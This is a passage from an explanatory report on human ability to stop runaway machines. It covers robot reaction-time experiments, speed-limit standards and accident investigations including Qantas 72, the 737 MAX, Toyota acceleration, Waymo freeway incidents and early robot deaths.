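Suppose that one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and that missing it is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. The formula then gives a threshold of about 10. Suppose also that dangerous movements look fairly different from safe ones, with average appearances three standard deviations apart. Even then, a person who followed the formula exactly would ignore 23% of the dangerous movements. If a supervisor's displeasure made a needless stop twice as bad, the figure would rise to 31%. Helander and Karwan warn about this effect and give pressure to "keep the line moving" as an example. They also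 note that people usually choose less extreme thresholds than the formula gives, which here would mean fewer misses and more needless stops.

The model was mainly a plan for future experiments, and few of its numbers had been fitted to data. Nine men aged 20 to 60 took part in a pilot study. Each man watched an arm move back and forth to a target and hit a button if the arm went too far. Each trial had 20 to 30 movements, and the arm overshot the target on three of them, at random points in the trial.

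| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Average overrun | Time for the arm to cover 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm | 2.0 s |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm | 1.2 s |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm | 0.67 s |

People reacted faster when the arm moved faster, so tripling its speed less than doubled the overrun. The average overrun rose almost linearly with speed, as if people noticed only once the arm was about 3.5 centimetres past the target, and it then kept moving for another 0.16 seconds. A faster arm covers those 3.5 centimetres sooner, but it also reaches a person sooner, so speed still reduces the time to spare. For someone 30 centimetres beyond the target, the time left after reacting falls from 1.6 seconds at the lowest speed to about 0.4 at the highest.

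The men in the pilot were quicker than Sugimoto's subjects, probably because their task was easier. They only had to watch for an overshoot, while Sugimoto's subjects, like someone programming a robot, were operating the machine and had to realise that it was not doing what they had asked.

### Movements that nobody notices

Reaction time doesn't matter if the person never notices the movement. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that this may be the main problem, since technicians have to concentrate on other things while they work near a robot. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* therefore counted missed movements as well as measuring overrun. Nine men in their twenties, none of whom worked with robots, had to stop an industrial robot when it moved unexpectedly. The experiment varied the cost of a decision along with the robot's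 speed and contrast, so it tested the model's trade-off between needless stops and missed movements.

For *A study of human performance*, a thesis at West Virginia University, Beauchamp (1989) had five students and four industrial workers monitor a robot while doing another task. Beauchamp varied the light, the noise, the robot's speed, its contrast with the background and the attention the other task required. When the robot's arm moved unexpectedly, it travelled further before people stopped it if the other task was more demanding, the arm moved faster or the movement began at the edge of their vision.

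Dim light (10 lux) also increased the overrun, but raising the light level above 100 lux made no difference. Poor light and low contrast seemed to have a larger effect at higher speeds. A factory can fix the lighting cheaply, but the effect of the second task is harder to remove because a technician near a robot is usually there to do something other than watch it.

Nagamachi's experiments in Japan in the 1980s, which Helander and Karwan also describe, suggest that slow robots can make people careless. In one, students stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, but only 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14. This left the students 0.42 seconds to react at the higher speed and less than a tenth of a second at the lower one, which is too short for almost anyone to react if the arm had failed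 to stop.

In another experiment, the robot dropped a part beneath its arm and paused, and the students judged how dangerous it would be to pick the part up. They considered pauses of three or four seconds completely safe at every speed. Nagamachi thought they were wrong and that the robot should have been switched off first. Helander and Karwan doubt how much these answers reveal about factories, because students in a university laboratory may assume that the researchers will not let them get hurt. Their objection is fair, but robot programmers may also come to trust a robot that has never hit them.

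A robot's appearance also affects how people respond to it. Joseph Engelberger, who helped found the robot industry, observed that people find it easier to keep track of a small robot than a large one. *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) found that an arm's size and number of joints affected people's behavior more than their reported feelings.

### Reaching for the button

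Someone who has noticed the movement and decided to stop it may still have to find the emergency stop button. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested where on the pendant the button should go and how large it should be. At the time, manufacturers were putting it on the front, top or sides, and a draft American standard specified neither the position nor a minimum diameter.

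In an experiment by Collins, twelve men aged 21 to 30 rested three fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, they lifted their fingers and hit the emergency stop button. Collins tested ten button positions and two button sizes, and each man made three stops with every combination, 60 in all. The timer started when the fingers left the pad, so it measured only the reach, not the time needed to notice the fault and decide to act.

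The quickest combination was a one-inch button on the front of the pendant, at 0.110 seconds, and the slowest was a half-inch button on the left side, at 0.169 seconds. Collins recommended putting the button on the same face as the other controls so the hand doesn't have to change direction.

Participants were faster with the larger button in every position, but only by 0.01 seconds on average. The model's version of Fitts' law predicts that, for any reach of an inch or more, doubling the button's diameter should save at least 0.05 seconds, about three times the largest saving Collins measured. The model's constants therefore need adjusting before anyone uses them to design a pendant.

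The best combination of button position and size saved 0.06 seconds over the worst. At 25 centimetres per second, the arm moves 1.5 centimetres in that time. The improvement is worthwhile because it costs almost nothing, but it is small compared with the 0.89-second difference between an average reaction and a slow one in Sugimoto's experiment. A well-placed button also doesn't help somebody who has put the pendant down.

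### Drivers who take back control

A driver who has to take over from an automated car has a harder task than someone with a stop button, because the car is still moving and the driver must work out what is happening on the road, then steer or brake correctly. Researchers study this in driving simulators using a takeover request, a signal to resume control.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second signals the driver to take over 150 metres before a blocked lane, which leaves five seconds to respond. One driver turns the wheel after a second without checking the next lane and hits another car. In the robot model, this is a wrong decision. Another driver checks the mirrors so carefully that no time remains to brake or change lanes, which the model classifies as a late response.

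*Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people traded speed against accuracy, one with a takeover request in a driving simulator and the other with a search-and-collect task in a virtual factory. A driver who takes over quickly can still crash, so takeover time alone is a poor measure of whether a driver has regained control. An engineer scoring a fault's controllability needs to know how many drivers avoid the collision, which may differ from the number who touch the wheel in time.

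The same caution applies to aircraft, whose designers also make assumptions about how quickly crews will respond, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX. Drivers in a simulator also know that a crash will not hurt them, which could make them calmer or less careful than drivers on the road.

### Why forewarned volunteers look better than they are

Every subject in these robot experiments had some reason to expect a malfunction. Collins told the men that the robot was newly installed and often malfunctioned, and gave them 20 practice stops before taking measurements. They stood behind a plywood barrier and had no other task. The men in the pilot study also practised, and then saw the robot overshoot in roughly one movement out of ten.

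The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of how much more often a person misses a dangerous movement when such movements are rare. With the same costs and the same ability to tell the movements apart as before, a person who sees one dangerous movement in ten should use a threshold of about 0.09 and would miss only about 1% of them. When one movement in 1,000 is dangerous, the same person would miss 23%. They miss more because they have correctly learned that odd-looking movements are usually harmless, even though their eyesight and reflexes are unchanged.

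Researchers cannot easily remove this bias, because after the first malfunction the subject knows that another may follow. If one person makes 60 stops, only the first can be a true surprise. Helander and Karwan recognised the problem and proposed long sessions with rare signals, which would give a better estimate of missed movements but take many hours to collect a few data points.

More recent robot experiments often have a similar setup. In *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, 17 volunteers watched a robot arm move past a wine glass and released a joystick whenever they thought the arm might hit it. The researchers had warned them about possible collisions. This was reasonable for a study of brain activity, but the results give little idea of how an unprepared person would react.

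A real worker might do better than the volunteers in a few respects. Most of the subjects had never worked with robots, and an experienced technician may recognise a wrong movement sooner. Collins argued that experience would make little difference to the reach for the emergency stop, because workers rarely press it anyway. More importantly, a worker who sees the arm coming can step back. The model covers only the decision to hit the button, although Helander and Karwan say that it could include running away. The experiments give an optimistic estimate of how often people could stop the machine, but they don't measure how often people could escape it.

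The experiments are also too small to show whether more or fewer than one worker in 100 would fail to step aside, which the comparison between the runaway arm and the slipping castings depended on. If each man in the pilot study completed one trial at each of four speeds, the study produced 108 overshoots. Even if the men had caught every one, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 36, at 95% confidence. Repeated tries by the same nine men also provide less information than single tries by 108 different people would.

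### Where the limit of 25 centimetres per second came from

Because people can reliably stop only a slow robot, standards limit a robot's speed while someone works close to it. A 1986 standard from the Robotic Industries Association, an American trade body, set the limit at 25 centimetres per second. ISO proposed the same figure, and OSHA repeated it in its 1987 guidelines.

Other bodies chose lower limits. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, used six inches (about 15 centimetres) per second, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. The Japanese guidance recommended 14 centimetres per second as the automatic setting, but appeared to let the operator raise it to as much as 50. As far as Helander and Karwan could tell, only the Japanese figure came from an experiment. An arm moving at that speed covers 20 centimetres in about 1.42 seconds.

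Helander and Karwan called the limit of 25 centimetres per second "clearly arbitrary" and reported that members of the American committee responsible for related standards recognised this. Etherton records the justification that people could recognise a hazard and react to it at that speed. This is true of an average person who is paying attention. An arm moving at that speed takes 0.8 seconds to cover 20 centimetres, which is longer than the 0.53 seconds Sugimoto's subjects took on average but much shorter than 1.42 seconds. The committee may have picked the figure for convenience, since it is ten inches per second rounded to the nearest centimetre.

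Beauchamp later used the results of the West Virginia experiment to calculate a safer speed limit of 17 centimetres per second. The recommendation applied to robots without a dead-man switch, which a worker must keep holding for the robot to move. With such a switch, the worker doesn't have to reach for a button but still has to notice that something is wrong.

The 2025 edition of the international robot standard still uses the higher figure, capping reduced speed at 250 millimetres per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Since 7 September 2026, robot makers have been able to use the standard to show that they comply with the EU's current machinery law. But DGUV's *Industrial robots* advises going slower than the cap wherever the robot could crush someone.

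The rules for enforcing the speed limit have become stricter. DGUV notes that an earlier edition let manufacturers rely on the hand-held switch alone, without safety-rated speed monitoring. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the new edition requires such monitoring for Class II robots during manual operation. That class includes most industrial robots. For a runaway arm, this requirement is probably a bigger improvement than lowering the limit by a few centimetres per second. If the only position sensor freezes, a speed limiter that relies on it calculates a speed of zero, however fast the arm is moving.

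## Investigations of machines that acted against or without their operators

The volunteers in the robot experiments knew that a fault was coming, and most had one thing to watch and one way to stop it. Airline crews and drivers have neither advantage. In the best-documented real accidents in which a machine acted without a command, the operators responded, but they could not tell what was wrong or their controls could not override the machine in time. The evidence varies widely in quality, from a report of nearly 300 pages on a single flight to a company's brief denial.

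### Two dives on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA*, in 2011.

The A330 has no mechanical link between the pilots' controls and most of the surfaces that steer it. The pilot moves a sidestick, and flight control computers calculate how far to move each surface. If the aircraft approaches a limit of safe flight, the computers move the surfaces to keep it within that limit, whatever the pilot is doing. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls, and lowering the nose corrects this.

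Three identical data units measured this angle, each with its own sensor. Normally the computers averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed greatly from those of the other two units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead.

That was enough to deal with a single false reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 reports 50 for an instant. The computers keep using 2 for the next 1.2 seconds, by which time unit 1 has normally recovered. But if a second spike arrives just as the 1.2 seconds run out, it enters the average:

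(50 + 2) ÷ 2 = 26 degrees

An airliner at a 26-degree angle of attack would be deep in a stall, so the computers push the nose down. The middle value of the three readings would still have been 2 degrees.

Unit 1 began sending false data at 12:40:26 local time. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded on and off, although they usually call for opposite responses. The captain noticed that the speed and altitude on his own display were fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, but the flight control computers were still using the false data.

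Two minutes after the fault began, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and fell 46 metres in that time. Faster reflexes would have made little difference, because the delay was in the aircraft's response. The aircraft lost 210 metres before he could begin returning it to its assigned altitude. The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, gentler dive followed less than three minutes later, and again the sidestick had no effect for at least two seconds.

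The pilots could switch off the faulty unit's air data with a button on the panel above them, but they had little reason to. The unit marked its false angles as valid when it sent them to the computers, and the fault message the crew saw concerned the unit's other half, which tracks position and movement. They followed the instructions on their screen, including one to turn a flight control computer off and on again. Soon the messages were scrolling too quickly for them to deal with. By satellite phone, the airline's engineers noted that the faults all seemed to involve unit 1, but they had no action to recommend yet. They later suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which did not stop the warnings.

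The first false command lasted less than two seconds, which limited the dive. Each flight control computer also calculated its commands in two channels, and when the channels disagreed, tasks were transferred between the computers. After the second dive, these transfers left the system in a mode that lacked some automatic protections, including the usual one against a high angle of attack. The software therefore had less power to override the pilots for the rest of the flight. The crew saw a message about the change but still worried about a third dive until they landed at Learmonth, 50 minutes after the first dive.

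Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during the aircraft's development had not revealed the weakness in the algorithm. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it. The investigators never established what triggered the fault in the data unit, which worked normally after a restart.

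The investigators also judged that the weakness had been within the limits set by the certification rules. The rules required events with "hazardous" effects, such as serious injury to a small proportion of the people on board, to occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. This was the only known dive of its kind in 28 million hours. But because that rate rests on a single event, the true rate could have been as high as one in 5 million hours at 95% confidence, twice the limit.

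### One sensor and repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX also began with false angle of attack readings, but their pilots had switches that could disable the system responsible. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. When the angle rose too far in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The first three safety issues listed in the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) are MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser.

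Three features of MCAS made each other worse. Because it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, it had nothing to compare a false reading with. One activation could tilt the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as in an earlier design. A pilot could interrupt it and reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

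Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees before letting go. The stabiliser is one degree further out after each round. After three rounds the error is three degrees, which is more than a whole activation adds, and the pilot is losing control despite responding every time.

On Flight 610, the sensor on the captain's side read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the displays on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The captain countered its commands more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

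The same aircraft had flown with the same fault the previous evening and landed safely. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, took more than three minutes to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches, then adjusted it by hand for the rest of the flight. They knew no more about MCAS than the next crew did, but they didn't need a full diagnosis to land safely. They only had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it should not.

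Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise and counter an uncommanded movement within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

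The NTSB, the US accident investigator, examined such assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews it studied had faced several alarms at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed. Air101 (2019), an aviation blog, quotes an NTSB official as saying that Boeing's simulator tests had left out some of the alerts that would accompany the fault. Boeing's tests were therefore closer to the robot experiments than to the two accident flights. In its recommendations, the NTSB did not analyse the pilots' own actions, so it did not establish how much better another crew could have done.

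The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 diagnosed the fault and stopped MCAS, but the aircraft remained unsafe because its stabiliser was stuck in the wrong position. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told airlines about the fault and the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser motor. The crew used these switches within minutes of take-off. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented them from turning the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. Flight data indicate that they restored the power, presumably to use the thumb switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

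Indonesia's investigators also found faults in the sensor's earlier repair, the airline's maintenance and the way the Lion Air crew shared their work. These faults and the software all contributed to the crash. The miscalibrated sensor was an ordinary defect that became fatal because MCAS could act on its readings repeatedly.

### Toyota and the cause that nobody could settle

In both aircraft cases, flight recorders preserved the false input and the commands that followed. Investigators of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars had much less evidence. In the late 2000s, many American drivers complained that their cars had surged forward when they were not pressing the accelerator, or had kept accelerating after they released it. Toyota had replaced the cable between pedal and engine with an electronic throttle. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer used the readings to control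 a motor that opened the throttle. A fault in the computer could therefore, in principle, open the throttle against the driver's wishes.

A floor mat could also trap the pedal, and some pedals were slow to spring back. Toyota recalled millions of cars for these mechanical defects, but these defects could not explain every complaint. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

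NASA's engineers studied the circuits, tested cars and analysed the throttle software. They found no evidence of an electronic malfunction causing large unintended accelerations, according to Michael Kirsch, who worked on the study. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced this finding in February 2011. According to IEEE Spectrum, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further and declared categorically that there was no electronic cause.

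NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) warns that nobody can prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the lack of proof that the throttle system was at fault does not rule it out. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the study, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how it and NASA reached their conclusions. The complaint is about openness and is not evidence of an electronic fault, but it matters more when officials strongly state a conclusion that the engineers had not shown.

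NHTSA favored pedal error as the explanation for many of the remaining crashes. A driver who means to brake presses the accelerator instead, then presses harder when the car surges. As with the reversed sensor in the robot arm, each correction increases the error. The driver honestly reports that the brakes failed and the engine raced. According to National Academies reviewers, NHTSA drew on its whole database of complaints, warranty records and crash investigations, as well as the NASA study. Most of the data recorders that NHTSA could read from crashed cars showed no sustained braking before impact.

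That is the strongest evidence for pedal error, and it fits a pattern investigators had found in other makes of car since the 1980s, before electronic throttles were common. However, a recorder in the car gets its data from the car's own electronics, so a severe enough electronic fault could affect the throttle and also corrupt the record. This is unlikely to have happened in most of the crashes, but it could have happened in a few.

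Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry in 2007 when it sped off a highway exit and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Skid marks suggested that Bookout had tried to stop. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, spent months examining Toyota's source code. In October 2013, he told an Oklahoma jury that the corruption of a single bit of memory could stop a task that controlled both the throttle and several safety checks, and that the remaining checks would not always detect the failure.

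Barr added that if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, one of those checks would cut the engine's power only after the driver lifted their foot off the brake. Few drivers would do that in a runaway car. The design also put the throttle and some of its protections in the same task, much as the walking robot's link monitor and obstacle detector shared one computer.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded 3 million dollars, and the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Toyota correctly objected that Barr had not shown that the fault occurred in Bookout's car, but this would have been hard for anyone to show because a corrupted bit disappears when the computer restarts. A civil jury decides which account is more likely, so the verdict does not contradict NASA's engineers, who found no evidence of an electronic fault in the accidents they studied.

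Barr's testimony established that the software had serious weaknesses, and the recorder data make pedal error the likelier cause of most crashes. Neither can show what caused an individual crash if no trace of the fault survives. The brake is usually the best defence under either explanation, provided that the driver is actually pressing it. A car's brakes can normally overcome an open throttle, although a driver who pumps them loses the vacuum assistance they rely on. After the study, the U.S. Department of Transportation considered requiring a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver presses both pedals. An override protects against a trapped pedal, but it can't help a driver who presses the wrong one. It also might not help against a software fault if it ran on the computer that had failed.

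### Two robots that seemed out of control

Far less evidence is available about two robot incidents from 2026. In one, a robot in a restaurant in Cupertino, California, appeared to be out of control, though the company says it was not malfunctioning. In the other, a robot thrashed about at the World Robot Conference in Beijing.

The company's statement about the Cupertino robot may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether the staff lost control of the robot. Suppose somebody places a restaurant robot too close to a table and it performs a programmed dance. Its motors, sensors and program could all work perfectly while its arms swept plates onto the floor. If the staff could end the dance with a button, the problem would be poor placement, but if they had to hold on to the robot until the routine finished, they would have lost control of it even though it had not malfunctioned.

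A robot may thrash because it is falling and trying to regain its balance, because a false sensor reading makes its controller drive a joint back and forth, or because a remote operator sent a bad command. These cases could look alike to an onlooker. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the robot's log of commands and joint positions, the time when somebody first tried to stop it, and how long it kept moving afterwards. Without that information, these incidents are evidence that robots sometimes move alarmingly near people, but only weak evidence about loss of control.

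### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

The robotaxi company Waymo had a more serious series of incidents in 2026, documented in recall filings and a regulator's order. Waymo itself described the first group in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

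The filing attributes the defect to cars giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that fails to recognise the cones has a wrong process model, while one that drives through them because it gives more weight to another hazard has a faulty rule for choosing its actions. The filing does not specify how many of the 13 cars had each problem, and its field for the cause is blank.

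CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple whose Waymo robotaxi drove through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. One of them, Elliot Slade, recalled seeing signs and lights as the car sped up and thinking they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

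Waymo updated the software on all the affected cars by 29 June. The update was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, give the zones higher priority and slow a car when it might be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone, which suggests that their ability had been limited.

The problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the later recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of the 11 involved a collision or injury.

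An incident on 6 November most resembles a runaway. Highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so others could clear debris. A driverless Waymo passed the stopped traffic, moved briefly onto the shoulder and tried to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers to keep it back, and the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

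The car fits the definition of a runaway because nobody had told it to pass the police and something outside its control loop had to stop it. It is less clear whether the operators had lost control in the full sense, since nobody was hurt and the public accounts do not establish whether Waymo's remote staff tried to intervene. Like the passers-by around the walking robot, the officers could see the danger but could not give the machine a command it would follow.

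Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV told CBS News that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

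On 19 November the company filed two further recalls, which, according to Rivers, appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. The company had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

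Waymo had better control over its fleet than over a single car on Interstate 280. It could take every car off the freeways by changing where they were allowed to drive, without knowing exactly what was wrong with the software. No airline could have stopped MCAS that way during a flight. But Waymo had not managed to correct the cars' behaviour, and it took them off the freeways only after they had been among road workers again. The car that passed the police was also in a situation it had presumably met rarely in training, an example of the difficulty with learned controllers.

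### What stopped the machines, and what did not

The table lists the three explanations for the Toyota crashes separately because the answers depend on which one is right. It also includes the Lion Air flight that landed safely.

| Case | Was a part broken? | Could the operators diagnose the fault? | Did a stop exist? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Yes, a data unit, and the software had a design flaw | Only in part | Yes, a button for the unit's air data | The crew had no prompt to use it |
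| Lion Air, the evening before the crash | Yes, a miscalibrated sensor | Well enough to act | Yes, two cut-out switches | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | Yes, the same sensor | No | Yes, the same switches | The crew did not use them |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes, a sensor gave false readings | Apparently | Yes, two cut-out switches | It stopped MCAS, but the crew could not correct the stabiliser by hand |
| Toyota, trapped pedal | No, a mat held the pedal down | Sometimes | Yes, brake, neutral gear or ignition | Not always |
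| Toyota, wrong pedal | No | No, the driver believed the foot was on the brake | Yes, the brake | The driver did not use it |
| Toyota, alleged software fault | Nobody found a broken part | Hardly | Yes, brake, neutral gear or ignition | Disputed |
| Cupertino robot | The company denies a malfunction | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Beijing robot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo on Interstate 280 | No report of one | Unknown | Remote staff could assist, with unclear power to stop the car | Police cruisers blocked it |

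In every case with enough evidence to judge, there was some means of stopping or limiting the machine. When it failed, this was usually because the operators did not know they needed it. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake, for example, has the familiar brake pedal within reach. On the Airbus, the relevant button was one of many, and the warnings drew the pilots' attention elsewhere.

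These accidents only partly fit the robot experiments. The model of reaction time by Helander and colleagues includes a stage for deciding whether a movement is dangerous, and everyone in these accidents completed that stage quickly. They then had to work out which of several systems was causing the movement while that system kept acting. The model does not include this step, which took minutes on the Lion Air flight that landed safely. Experiments in which drivers take back control from an automated car are more similar to these accidents, since those drivers must also work out what is happening.

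Engineers who rate controllability could use these cases as a warning against counting a stop as effective simply because it exists. A better estimate would include the chance that the operator identifies the right control and uses it while it can still help. With invented figures, if seven crews in ten recognise the fault in time, nine in ten of those choose the right switch and the aircraft is still recoverable in eight of ten remaining cases, the chance of success is:

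0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.50

Each figure looks respectable, but half the crews would fail. On the road vehicle scale, that belongs in the worst class.

An ordinary broken part started the trouble on both types of aircraft, as a frozen sensor did on the robot arm. The Toyota kept accelerating because its pedal was trapped, even though no broken part or software fault was involved.

### Events that leave no report

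Investigations usually begin with an accident, so these cases are drawn from failures that became serious. The ATSB classed the Qantas dives as an accident because people on board suffered serious injuries. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. If everyone had been strapped in, the same false data and two commands might have hurt few people, and the investigation might have been much shorter.

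Earlier warnings are also easy to miss. The Qantas data unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, without causing a dive, and it was back in use two years later. A different unit failed in the same way on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. A count of dives would have included only one of the three recognised failures in 128 million hours of operation.

The Lion Air crew who landed safely also left an incomplete record. They reported some symptoms to the mechanics, but not the shaking control column or their use of the cut-out switches. The next crew therefore took over an aircraft that its pilots had nearly lost control of the night before, with no account of how those pilots had recovered. If successful recoveries often go unrecorded like this, accident files make operators seem less capable and machines more reliable than they are.

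Not knowing how often the cars came across a closed lane is as much of a problem as the missing events. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker. At that pace it made about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, so its 11 closed-lane incidents amount to one in about 260,000 trips. But many of those trips never used a freeway, and few of the rest can have passed a closed lane. To know how reliably the cars handle closed lanes, an engineer would have to divide 11 by the number of times they came across one. The filings on the incidents could be the same whether the cars met 1,100 closed lanes and failed at one in 100, or met 110,000 and failed at one in 10,000.

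California has begun to collect more of the missing data. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, as well as miles travelled. These reports should include some failures that end without a collision. They might still omit a car that drives smoothly through a closed lane at night when no workers or witnesses are present.

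## How often robots injure people by running out of control

Runaways probably cause a minority of robot injuries, perhaps around one in ten. This estimate is rough because none of the accident records counts runaways separately. The records, which for factory robots go back to the 1970s, also include ordinary accidents, so they are better for estimating the share than investigations of single accidents, which can show how a runaway happens. Most victims in the records seem to have been within reach of a robot that was following its program or a start signal, often while they cleared a jam or made a repair.

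### The first deaths

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand. The automatic system that normally fetched them was giving false stock readings or, by another account, working too slowly. One of its one-ton transfer vehicles hit Williams from behind, killed him and kept working. Colleagues found his body half an hour later. The system's manufacturer blamed Ford for letting him enter without locking off the machinery.

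On 4 July 1981, Kenji Urada became the first person in Japan to die in a robot accident. He was a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi and was checking a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the robot's power, but he jumped over it and then apparently started the robot by accident. The robot pinned him against another machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it.

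Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, investigated a third death, at a die-casting company in July 1984. The robot took castings out of one machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into another. An operator with 15 years' experience went inside the safety rails, perhaps to blow away scrap metal with an air hose. The robot was working normally, and as it turned, its rear end trapped him against a steel "safety pole". The company had put up the pole to restrict the arm in case of "loss of control", but the pole created the crushing point that killed him.

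None of the three accounts describes a robot making a movement that nobody had commanded, although Urada's robot was faulty. But the deaths of Urada and the die-cast operator come close to loss of control in another way, because people nearby could not get the robot off the victim. In the 1984 accident, the robot stalled against the operator's chest and kept pushing. His colleagues tried several times to move it with its handheld programming unit before the director of manufacturing freed him with a unit from another robot.

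Sanderson and colleagues described the 1984 case as the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, but Williams had died more than five years earlier, and a jury had awarded his family 10 million dollars in 1983. Since specialists missed a death that had been in the newspapers, they probably missed many less serious injuries too.

### Near misses in Japan and injuries in Sweden

By 1982 Japan had more than 90,000 robots, but too few accident reports for useful statistics, so Kawaguchi and colleagues also collected near misses and studied how people worked near robots. They traced runaways to control system failures and to electrical noise, meaning stray signals that disturb the controller. The other reliability problem they singled out was robots dropping the parts they were holding. The swinging arm and the dropped casting are examples of these two dangers.

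They reported the causes of 18 near misses as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers.

| Cause | Near misses |
|---|---|
| Robot malfunctioned in normal operation | 1 |
| Robot malfunctioned during programming or testing | 3 |
| Malfunction during manual operation | 3 |
| Malfunction during inspection, adjustment or repair | 3 |
| Connected equipment malfunctioned in normal operation | 1 |
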